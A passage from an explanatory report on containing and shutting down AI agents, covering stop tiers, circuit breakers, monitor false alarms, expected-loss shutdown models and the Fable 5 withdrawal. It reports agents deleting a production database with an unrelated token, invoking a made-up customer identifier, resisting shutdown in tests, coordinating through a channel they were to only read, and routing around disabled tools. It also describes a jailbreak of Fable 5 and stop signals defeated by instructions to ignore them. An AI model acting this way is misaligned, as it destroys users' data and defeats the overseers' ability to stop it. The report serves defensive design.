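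| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply standard monitoring and change control |

A low-criticality dependency that is degradable would presumably belong in Tier 4 too.

Shelby gives the example of a firm that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm has scrapped the old rules and has no other way to do the work, the model is in Tier 1. A customer-service assistant is in Tier 2 as long as a staffed contact centre could absorb its work, but it moves towards Tier 1 if the firm cuts those staff. The refund agent would also start in Tier 2, because contact-centre staff could take over its work.

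The tiers are useful for deciding where to prepare for the loss of an AI system, but they are a poor guide to the damage an agent can do while it is running. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database, yet Shelby's two axes would probably have put it in Tier 4, with the lightest controls, because a developer could have done its work by hand. An operator would need to add blast radius as a third axis, so that wide access alone is enough to move an agent out of the lowest tier.

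A correctness threshold has a similar weakness. It can catch a gradual rise in wrong decisions, but one destructive action among thousands of correct ones barely changes an average, which is why Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of theirs. Shelby tells security architects to confine autonomous components and give them narrow, short-lived credentials. Organisations have to rely on those limits, rather than on a tolerance, to control irreversible actions.

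Shelby's framework is a proposal that he illustrates with stylised examples. He reports no field test, so nobody knows whether firms that use it recover faster or detect errors sooner. He acknowledges that the classification is qualitative. Many agents use models through an outside supplier's interface, and he also acknowledges that monitoring is much harder in that case, because the supplier may change the version without notice.

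### A refund agent with three tolerances

Suppose the payments company's agent decides 50 refund claims an hour, day and night. A refund is wrong if the agent pays a claim it should have refused or refuses one it should have paid. The company sets three tolerances, with figures invented here for illustration:

- The refund service may be down for at most 24 hours, which would leave 1,200 claims waiting.
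- A single fault may cause at most 100 wrong refunds.
- The company must detect a fault early enough to stop the agent before the hundredth wrong refund.

The time allowed for detection depends on how bad the fault is:

detection time = (limit on wrong refunds / wrong refunds per hour) − time needed to stop the agent

If a fault makes one refund in five wrong, the agent produces 10 wrong refunds an hour and reaches the limit after 10 hours. If it takes an hour to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent and for that person to do it, the company has 9 hours to notice the fault.

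Suppose the company relies on complaints, and the first one anybody takes seriously arrives after 30 hours. The agent makes 310 wrong refunds before it stops, and repairs take 6 hours. A company with only the first tolerance would record 6 hours of downtime against a limit of 24 and conclude that it had done well, even though the other two tolerances show a serious failure.

Random checks would find the fault sooner. Suppose staff check each refund with a probability of 3% or 6%, as soon as the agent makes it, and always recognise a wrong one. The chance that they miss every one of n wrong refunds is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the probability of a check. The last two columns give the chance that they find at least one in time:

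| Share of refunds that are wrong | Wrong refunds per hour | Time left to detect the fault | Found in time with 3% checks | Found in time with 6% checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 99 hours | 95% | over 99% |
| 20% | 10 | 9 hours | 94% | over 99% |
| 100% | 50 | 1 hour | 78% | 95% |

Checking 6% of refunds takes only about three checks an hour and gives a reasonable chance of catching even a total failure. A total failure is harder to catch in time than a milder fault because the agent makes half of the permitted errors during the hour it takes to stop it. Stopping the agent faster would help as much as doing more checks.

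Real checks would perform worse. Staff who judge a refund from the same faulty record as the agent will approve the same mistakes. Also, if 1% of refunds are wrong even on a good day, staff making three checks an hour will find an ordinary mistake about five times a week, and the company can't stop the agent each time. It could wait for a second wrong refund before raising the alarm, but that would cut the chance of catching a total failure in time from 95% to about 81%.

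A limit on the number of wrong refund decisions also counts them all equally. Refusing a £900 claim from someone who needs the money for rent is worse than paying a £5 claim twice, so the company would want a limit on value as well, and probably a rule that large claims go to a person.

The tolerances can also conflict. Stopping the agent limits the number of wrong refunds but causes downtime. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes the same conflict in cyber-attacks, where a firm that revokes credentials or takes systems offline to contain an intruder may push an important service outside its impact tolerance, with regulatory consequences. Under the FCA's guidance, a firm should generally not keep to its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients. If the refund company needs 30 hours to find the fault, it can therefore defend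 leaving the agent off for longer than 24 hours. It would be in a better position if its staff could decide the most urgent claims in the meantime.

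## How can an agent be contained, and what does containment cost?

An operator who suspects a problem with an agent can slow it down to give people more time to investigate. The operator can also partially contain it by removing some of its powers, such as writing or spending, while letting it keep running. Ending the run usually stops the most harm, but also the most legitimate work.

Containment friction here means the delay, cost and lost legitimate work that a containment measure imposes. If the café chain suspends all ordering because of one suspicious milk order, the bread that doesn't arrive the next morning is friction. This friction is a side effect, and the chain wants as little of it as possible for a given amount of protection. Organisations also add friction on purpose. After the Kiro incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The review slows engineers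 down to give a second person a chance to notice a mistake, so removing the delay would also remove the protection.

How much friction a measure causes depends partly on how narrowly the operator can apply it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. An operator who can't separate one agent, customer or tool from the rest has the same problem on a smaller scale.

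### From spending limits to ending the run

The table lists seven measures, from mildest to most severe, as they would apply to the café chain's purchasing agent. The order is approximate. For example, disabling a tool that the agent rarely uses is less disruptive than making the whole agent read-only.

| Measure | What it stops | What keeps running | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
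| Rate or spending limit | Actions above the limit | Everything below it, including wrong orders | Unusually large or urgent orders |
| Human approval for chosen actions | Those actions, until someone agrees | All other actions | Orders that wait for an approver, especially at night |
| Read-only mode | Orders, payments and changes to records | Reading, searching and drafting | Any task that ends in a change |
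| Disabling one tool | One route to an action | Every other tool | Every task that needs that tool |
| Revoking credentials | Access to the accounts they open | Work on other accounts, and jobs those accounts have already accepted | Other software that shares the credentials |
| Cutting network access | New contact with outside systems | Local programs, and jobs that outside services have accepted | Nearly everything, often including remote logging |
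| Ending the run | New actions from that run | Other runs, scheduled jobs and orders already placed | Everything, including half-finished tasks |

A rate limit doesn't prevent wrong actions, but it puts a ceiling on their cost:

maximum loss = actions allowed per hour × largest loss per action × hours until someone stops the agent

If an agent is limited to five orders an hour and £200 per order, it can waste at most £6,000 in six unchecked hours. Without either limit, there is no maximum. The total can also exceed £6,000 if the harness counts each run's orders separately, because ten parallel runs could then place fifty orders an hour.

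Human approval only helps if the approver sees what will happen. When the oat milk supplier switched from single cartons to cases of twelve, a clerk who saw "oat milk, 40" on the screen would have approved 40 cases, or 480 cartons. She would have had a better chance of noticing if the harness had fetched and displayed the supplier's total price. The harness must also carry out exactly the order she approved, so the agent must not be able to edit it afterwards.

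An agent in read-only mode can still leak information. A web search sends the search terms to another company, so an agent that can read customer records and search the web could disclose a customer's address. It is also safer to enforce the restriction through the database account's permissions than through a list of tools, because a tool with "read" in its name may do more than read.

Perez points out that an agent's program may respond to a disabled tool by retrying, substituting another tool or reaching the same service through a different channel. If the café chain disables "place order" but leaves the agent its email account, the agent could still email the supplier to ask for the milk.

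Revoking a credential works even if the operator can't find the machine on which the agent is running, because the supplier's own system then refuses the agent's order. But it is hard to know which credentials to revoke. The PocketOS agent used a token from a file that had nothing to do with its task, and nobody would have thought to cancel that one first. An operator in doubt may have to replace them all. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, including those that software uses, and when the organisation last actually did so. Some services also issue temporary passes that stay valid after the password behind them changes, so the operator has to cancel those as well.

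If the model runs on a provider's servers, cutting all network access separates the harness from the model, so the agent can't plan anything new. Cutting access may also stop logs from reaching the people who need them. Many hosting systems automatically restart a program that stops unexpectedly, so if the operator ends the run without turning this feature off, the agent may be running again within a minute.

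### Why one stop may leave the agent running

Perez identifies six places where somebody can interrupt a running agent. A stop at any one of them leaves something going elsewhere.

| Where the stop applies | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Retries, other tools and other channels | The company that deployed the agent |
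| The server that runs the harness | A new copy of the harness on another server | That company or its cloud provider |
| The servers that run the model | The harness, with tool requests under way | Model provider |
| The processors underneath | Processors already in use, because export controls cover their purchase and not their operation | Chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | Effects in other systems, while the logs may be damaged | Utility or data centre |

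Suppose the café chain asks its model provider to close its account at 9:00. The harness still sends an order for 40 cases of oat milk at 9:01, because it received the request at 8:59. If the developers have also set up a second model provider in case the first one fails, the harness switches to it and keeps running despite the attempted stop. Shutting down the harness's server instead would prevent both problems, but it wouldn't stop a second copy of the harness that someone left running in a test environment.

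No single party can see or control all of this. The café chain controls the harness but not the model's servers, and the model provider doesn't know which suppliers have accepted orders. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that provides for stopping an agent at several of these places at once.

His list is incomplete, as he acknowledges. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. If an operator stops such agents one at a time but leaves the channel open, the remaining agents can still coordinate.

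### Stops that the agent can ignore

A reliable mechanism for stopping an agent must operate outside the loop in which the model chooses its next action. Perez argues that it must use controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Revoking a credential or closing a connection, for example, blocks the agent's access whatever the model outputs.

A message asking the agent to stop is much weaker. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, although the tests were artificial and don't show how common this is in deployment. An agent can also obey a stop request from the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone who can message an agent may be able to stop it this way, so the operator's stop control needs to verify who is using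 it.

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) measured how well a stop inside the loop can work. Their benchmark, KillBench, tests how a website's owner can stop somebody else's agent when the owner controls only the site's content and can't reach the agent's harness, credentials or model. The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks and placed a stop signal in the second page each agent visited. They tried four kinds of signal on several models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3.

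The best kind of signal halted an average of 47.1% of the runs that the agent had not already refused. The rate varied widely, from almost every run in the most favourable combination to a small minority in others. On Grok-4.3, the share of all runs halted fell from 71% to 31% when the agent was instructed to disregard such signals. Anyone running a malicious agent would presumably include that instruction.

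The friction was severe. On 250 legitimate tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded 78.7% of the time without a signal and 22.0% with the best one. Another signal, which halted almost as many harmful runs on average, left the agent completing only 0.8% of its legitimate tasks. Lee and colleagues express the trade-off as a ratio:

cost per kill = legitimate success lost / harmful runs halted = (78.66 − 22.00) / 49.96 ≈ 1.13

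So for each percentage point of harmful runs it stopped, the best signal also reduced legitimate work by 1.13 points. The researchers ran each combination once and measured legitimate tasks on only one model, so the exact figures could change. The halt rates are also optimistic, because every agent that reached the second page saw the signal, and in practice an agent might never open the page that contains it.

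KillBench didn't test revoked credentials, blocked connections or shutdowns by the provider. A company can use those methods to stop its own agent, so it shouldn't rely on a signal the agent can ignore. A website owner may have no better option than such a signal. To limit friction, Lee and colleagues suggest putting signals only on pages where an agent could do serious damage, such as payment and account settings.

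### Circuit breakers and their thresholds

A person can't watch every action, so many containment measures need to start automatically. A circuit breaker is code that applies such a measure when a metric crosses a threshold. In ordinary software, it usually guards calls to another service. For example, the breaker might open after five failed calls in a row and reject further calls. A minute later it lets one trial call through, and it closes again if that call succeeds.

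That last step works poorly for agents because the supplier's website accepts a wrong order as readily as a right one, so a successful trial doesn't show that the fault is gone. A person should probably check the agent's work before the breaker closes. The breaker also has to measure something that changes when the agent goes wrong, such as spending, deletions or approved refunds.

Consider the refund agent again, which decides 50 claims an hour, and suppose it normally approves 40% of them. A fault raises the share to 50%, so the agent wrongly pays five claims an hour. The breaker counts approvals and starts again from zero every hour. If the claims are independent of each other, the number of approvals in an hour follows a binomial distribution, and the choice of threshold works out like this:

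| Approvals in one hour that trip the breaker | False cutoffs per year | Average time to catch the fault | Wrong refunds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 140 | 4 hours | 21 |
| 30 | 29 | 10 hours | 49 |
| 32 | 4 or 5 | 31 hours | 154 |
| 35 | about one in seven years | 300 hours | 1,500 |

The company had decided to tolerate at most 100 wrong refunds from one fault. A threshold of 30 keeps the average number within that limit, but it cuts off a healthy agent about every 12 days.

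Counting approvals over a longer period works better against a mild fault. In 12 hours a healthy agent should approve about 240 of 600 claims, and a breaker set at 275 would trip by accident only once or twice a year. The mild fault would reach 275 after about 11 hours, with 55 wrong refunds, or perhaps 90 if it began partway through a period. But if the agent started approving every claim, the 12-hour count could take five and a half hours to reach 275, after 165 wrong refunds. An hourly threshold of 35 would stop that fault within 42 minutes if it began at the start of an hour, after about 21 wrong refunds. The company therefore needs one breaker with a short period and a high threshold for gross faults, and another with a long period for small shifts.

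Real claims are less regular than this. If a cancelled concert brings in hundreds of valid claims at once, both breakers will trip even though the agent is working correctly. Counting repeated actions can't prevent a single catastrophic deletion. For irreversible actions the threshold has to be one, so the harness must hold the first attempt until somebody approves it.

A breaker could instead respond to a monitor that evaluates each step. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That would leave time to act, but the detection rate alone doesn't show whether an operator could tolerate the monitor's false alarms.

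### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, at least in an agent that anyone would want to keep using. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor detects 95% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. In a million actions:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

The 10,094 alarms include about 105 false ones for every real one, even though the monitor sounds accurate.

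If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, the review takes about 336 hours, or three and a half hours for each harmful action found. Few people will read the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. Reviewers who have nearly always been right to click "approve" start clicking it without looking, which is known as approval fatigue. If they do that half the time, the proportion of harmful actions they stop falls from 95% to below 48%, while the company still believes a person is checking.

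Perez writes that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely requires them to act, and that they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. In experiments where models tried to undermine human oversight, they succeeded as much because evaluators were inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilled. He also cites Ben Green's review of 41 oversight policies, which concluded that the policies make algorithmic systems look legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

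Adding more approvals can therefore make an agent less safe. It is better to ask for fewer and choose them carefully. Suppose only 1 action in 100 could do serious harm, which is 10,000 actions, and these include all 100 harmful ones. If the monitor examines only those 10,000, it still catches 95 harmful actions but raises just 99 false alarms. Nearly half of its alarms are now real, and one person could review all of them in a working day. However, this approach can miss a harmful action if the operator doesn't recognize that it is dangerous. The deletion at PocketOS used a token whose owner thought it could only manage web domains, so an operator might well not have selected that action for monitoring.

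A company can also use the ratio of false to true alarms to decide which measures to automate. When 105 false alarms accompany each true one, acting on every alarm pays only if a true alarm prevents at least 105 times the loss that a false one causes. If holding an order for a clerk costs £2, a true alarm must prevent more than about £210 of harm on average. If ending the run throws away £400 of work, it must prevent more than about £42,000. A breaker that triggers a mild measure can therefore have a much lower threshold than one that ends the run.

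An AI agent can respond to alarms without getting bored, but it may take containment action too readily. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four leading models as responders to 40 simulated security incidents each. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every incident, with a false positive rate of 82.5%, and typically acted at the fourth step, before it had gathered enough evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and acted in 62.5% of incidents, with a false positive rate of 45%. The models always identified the real threat when they acted, so their problem was a lack of restraint rather than poor detection. Newer models may do better, and 40 incidents is a small sample. A company that lets an AI responder revoke credentials should measure how often it does so wrongly, because each mistake stops legitimate work.

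### What it costs to check every action

Some operators have a second model check each action before it takes effect. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this using τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent changes airline bookings or shop orders. The agent must follow written rules, such as verifying the customer's identity first.

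The study tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups. In the simplest, the model's requests took effect immediately. The second set-up added a planning step and a checker that looked for general mistakes, and the strictest also gave the checker the written rules. The same model did the planning, acting and checking. Each model attempted 165 tasks three times in each set-up, for a total of 2,970 runs.

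A run counted as a success if the database ended up in the right state, and as a safe success if the agent also broke none of the rules. The table compares the simplest set-up with the strictest. Tokens are word fragments. Providers use them to measure a model's work and usually charge by the token.

| Model and task | Success, unchecked / checked | Safe success, unchecked / checked | Tokens per run, unchecked / checked |
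|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 32,500 / 90,100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.6% | 32,100 / 83,300 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 4.7% | 58,300 / 128,700 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 2.9% | 52,900 / 107,700 |

Checking at least doubled the number of tokens used and barely changed how many tasks the agents completed. The best safe success rate in the study was 5.3% (8 of 150 runs), for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the general checker, compared with 1 of 150 without checks. Each of the seven additional safe completions took about 1.5 million extra tokens.

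The agents had three attempts to get an action past the checker. If all three failed, the harness carried out the last version anyway. A real safety gate shouldn't do that, but it happened in only 28 runs and made almost no difference to the results.

Sah and colleagues also report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other data. They count 157 interventions in 345 of the model's retail runs with the strictest checks, but their breakdown of violations lists invented identifiers, such as made-up customer details, in 93.7% of its retail runs. The checker may have caught the violations it was designed to detect but missed the invented identifiers, since they note that checkers of this type often can't reliably determine where an identifier came from.

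In one unchecked run, a customer didn't want to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 instead, and the simulated shop opened an account. The agent then completed the task and received full marks. A real shop would probably have found no such customer, so the benchmark may make this shortcut look more effective than it would be in practice.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, interprets the study as evidence that a blocked agent searches for another plan that gets around the check. The data don't really establish that. The "John Doe" run had no checker, and the rate of unsafe success hardly rose when the researchers added one. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and looped or stalled. That looks more like inability than evasion, although a more capable agent might well find a way around the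 check. The survey is right on the narrower point that the proportion of bad actions a checker blocks doesn't show how many tasks the agent completes safely.

Both models are much weaker than the leading models of autumn 2026, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may recover better from a rejection. They also propose a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The harness would list every identifier its tools have returned during the session and reject any request that contains a different one. Ordinary code can do this with almost no tokens, and it would have stopped the agent from acting on an account number it had made up. The rule would need an exception for details that a customer types in, which the harness would have to take from the customer's message rather than from the agent's version of it.

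## When should an operator shut an agent down at once?

When a monitor raises an alarm about an agent, the operator usually has to respond before anyone knows whether the alarm is real. The operator can let the agent keep running during the investigation, restrict what it can do, or shut it down. The least harmful choice depends mainly on how likely the alarm is to be real, how fast a real fault would do damage, and how much the organisation loses while the service is down.

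### Comparing the expected losses

Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to pay its sellers, and an alarm suggests that the agent is sending money to the wrong accounts. Staff need T minutes to find out. The comparison needs six other quantities:

- p, the chance that the alarm is real
- h, the harm per minute if it is
- s, the loss per minute while the service is off
- R, the cost of restarting after a full stop
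- e, the share of the harm that partial containment removes
- k, the share of the service that partial containment costs

The expected loss from each choice is then:

keep running = p·h·T

partial containment = p·(1 − e)·h·T + k·s·T

full stop = s·T + R

In this invented example, a real fault costs $20,000 a minute, an outage costs $1,000 a minute, diagnosis takes 30 minutes and a restart costs $15,000. Holding every large payment for a clerk to review removes 90% of the harm but also 20% of the service.

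| Chance that the alarm is real | Keep running | Partial containment | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $3,000 | $6,300 | $45,000 |
| 5% | $30,000 | $9,000 | $45,000 |
| 30% | $180,000 | $24,000 | $45,000 |
| 80% | $480,000 | $54,000 | $45,000 |

Keeping the agent running is cheapest up to about 1.1%, partial containment from there to 65%, and a full stop above that. These thresholds are the points at which two of the costs are equal:

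lower threshold = k·s / (e·h) = 200 / 18,000 ≈ 1.1%

upper threshold = ((1 − k)·s·T + R) / ((1 − e)·h·T) = 39,000 / 60,000 = 65%

If the marketplace couldn't hold large payments, it would have to choose between the two extremes, and a full stop would be cheaper at anything above 7.5%. Partial containment therefore lets it avoid many full stops.

The monitor in the earlier example raised 105 false alarms for every real one, so p is just under 1%. With these costs, the marketplace should leave the agent running while someone investigates an alarm. Limiting the monitor to dangerous actions raised the share of real alarms to nearly half, which justifies partial containment but not a full stop.

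A longer diagnosis lowers the upper threshold, because the restart cost matters less in a long outage, but it doesn't change the lower one. If diagnosis takes two hours, the upper threshold falls to 46%.

The model is slightly biased against stopping because it includes the restart cost only for a full stop. If the fault is real, the marketplace would probably have to stop and restart the agent eventually under the other two choices as well. Adding this expected cost, p·R, to those choices lowers the upper threshold for a 30-minute diagnosis from 65% to 52%.

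### Where the model can mislead

Nobody knows p or h precisely during an incident, but a rough guess is often enough. If p is 10%, partial containment is the cheapest choice for any harm between about $2,200 and $130,000 a minute.

Overestimating e is more dangerous. If the agent finds another route around a disabled tool, so that partial containment removes only half of the harm, the upper threshold drops from 65% to 13%. An operator should therefore be much quicker to stop an agent when they don't know which route it is using, or when it seems to be working around its restrictions. Working around restrictions is rare in the public record. Among 1,213 incidents, Perez found only two systems that resisted an attempt to stop or correct them, a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer and the chatbot Grok.

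An average can also hide an extreme loss. Suppose 19 out of 20 real faults cost almost nothing, while the other costs $400,000 a minute. The average is still $20,000 a minute, so the model gives the same answer as before. But the rare fault would cost $12 million in half an hour. A firm that could not survive that loss should stop the agent on weaker evidence than the model requires.

Harm per minute is a reasonable measure for wrong payments, which accumulate, but a poor one for a single destructive action, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. For such an action, p·h·T should become p·q·L, where L is the size of the loss and q is the chance that the agent takes the action during the diagnosis. If a real fault has a 20% chance of destroying records worth $10 million, stopping the agent is better than letting it run whenever p is above 2.25%. Operators have a further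 reason to stop, because they can restart a healthy agent but may be unable to restore what a faulty one destroys. However, an outage can also do permanent harm. If a hospital's agent orders urgent drugs, the hospital can't treat stopping it as the safe choice unless someone else can place the orders.

The operator may also leave other people's losses out of the calculation. Suppose three-quarters of the misdirected money belongs to sellers who can't recover it from the marketplace. If the marketplace counts only its own share, the harm is $5,000 a minute. It would then do nothing until the chance of a real fault exceeded 4.4%, and would never order a full stop, even if it were certain of the fault. Perez makes the similar point that the party that profits from an agent may have little reason to interrupt it. A regulator, by contrast, may be too quick to order a stop because it doesn't pay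 for the outage.

An organisation can reduce some of these costs in advance. If staff can take over urgent payments and have practised restarting the agent, s might fall to $100 a minute and R to $1,500. A full stop would then cost $4,500 instead of $45,000 and become the cheapest choice at 6.5%. This supports the argument from recovery-oriented computing that cheap recovery makes false alarms tolerable.

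### How an abrupt stop can do harm

So far the model includes no harm from a stop beyond the lost service and the restart. Engineers who work with heavy machinery don't assume a stop is that harmless. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. The table adds a rough analogy for agents, which is not part of the standard.

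| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | End the run and revoke its credentials at once | Half-finished work |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Accept no new tasks, finish or cancel the current one, save the logs, then revoke the credentials | The agent acts for a little longer |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | Pause the run but leave its session and credentials in place | The credentials still work if the fault or an attacker can reach them |

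Even an escalator may need more than one kind of stop. Perez notes that an emergency stop can throw riders off balance, and describes a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually for ordinary halts.

Stopping the payment agent at once can lead to double payments. The agent sends a seller $900 and records the payment two seconds later. If the operator ends the run in between, the staff who take over see no record of the payment and send another $900. This is unlikely with one agent. But if the marketplace runs 500 copies, each making 20 payments an hour, a category 0 stop will interrupt five or six of them before they record a payment, which could lead to about $5,000 in double payments. A category 1 stop that gives every copy ten seconds to finish its records costs at most about $3,300, even if the alarm is real. That makes it slightly better here, but it would be the wrong choice if the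 step the agent was about to finish were the harmful one.

#### Process plants

A refinery or chemical plant holds material under heat and pressure, or in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power without regard to that state can cause the explosion or gas release that operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a planned order. An automatic system of sensors and valves does the same if a reading crosses a threshold. In a common design, losing power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state.

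Agents can have a similar default if the operator issues credentials that expire after a few minutes unless a separate monitor renews them. The agent then loses its access if the monitor fails. Jim Sherlock, a security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, recommends time-limited credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". However, a credential that expires between two linked transactions would cause the problem described above, so the harness should check how much time the credential has left before starting a payment.

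The safety system can itself be a target. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers responsible for safe shutdown. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An agent with administrator rights might tamper with its own stop controls in the same way.

#### Railways

A train that stops on an open line can be hit by the train behind it. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway's rules required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

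Other software may depend on a stopped agent in the same way. If the café chain halts its purchasing agent but not the agent that pays the invoices, the second agent keeps paying for the wrong deliveries. People who raise an alarm also need a response. When a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An employee who reports a faulty agent and hears nothing might start switching systems off without knowing what depends on them.

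#### What counts as a safe state

The accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 shows that stopping a system does not necessarily make it safe. An engineer parked a train of crude oil on a slope for the night. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped.

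For an agent, a safe state should at least meet these conditions:

- No scheduled job or automatic restart can bring the agent back.
- Its credentials no longer work, including any temporary passes.
- Every payment or order it has sent is complete, cancelled or on a list for staff to check.
- The logs and the list of unfinished work are stored where the agent can't change them.
- All of this remains true if nobody does anything further.

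The train did not meet the last condition. An agent is not in a safe state if it stays off only because an engineer keeps closing its window, or if its credentials work again as soon as a server reloads old settings.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A stop can also cause unnecessary losses because it affects too many people. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially dangerous requests. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

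Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government intervened on Friday 12 June.

Accounts of that day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a national security threat without giving details. Fortune (2026) also reports the 90-minute demand, but from a source familiar with Anthropic, so this may not be independent confirmation. Fortune adds, citing Politico, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario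 Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It used export-control rules to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Axios attributes the order to the White House, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

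Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't check nationality in real time. It left its other models running. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order, and received an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. The sources don't explain the delay, and some of it may have been legal or commercial discussion rather than technical work. Still, a company that fully controls access to a model may take hours to withdraw it.

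Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 globally on 1 July. Fable 5's users had been without it for more than 18 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The classifier gave Anthropic a form of partial containment that it had lacked on 12 June. In the model above, it has a high e for this technique and a low k.

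Stopping access only for users of certain nationalities would not have matched the hazard very well either, because, as far as the public accounts show, the bypass worked for anyone who knew the technique. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that companies assess whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would help a developer comply with another order of this kind, but the new classifier addressed the bypass more directly.

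It is hard to judge whether the stop was justified. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. But the company had a commercial interest in restoring access to its model, and the government has not published the directive or any specific finding about the threat, so outsiders can't compare the two sides' evidence or tell whether the directive set a condition for restoring access.

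### Who can stop an agent, and who can restart it?

Before an incident, an organisation should decide who can shut an agent down, because the person who notices a fault often lacks the authority to act. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The marketplace could go further and let anyone on duty hold large payments, since a false alarm would cost only $6,000. A mistaken full stop costs $45,000, so the marketplace might leave that decision to a named person who is always on call.

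People may fail to stop a machine even when they have the authority and a working button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling passengers to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though two cases can't prove that the campaign worked. Trained professionals hesitate too. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. An operator who has never stopped a live agent in a drill may also hesitate.

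#### What existing laws require

Of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping it possible: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Three of these concern a system in operation, and the other four concern a service or its use. California's law, for example, gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

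| Law | Who can stop a running system | When |
|---|---|---|
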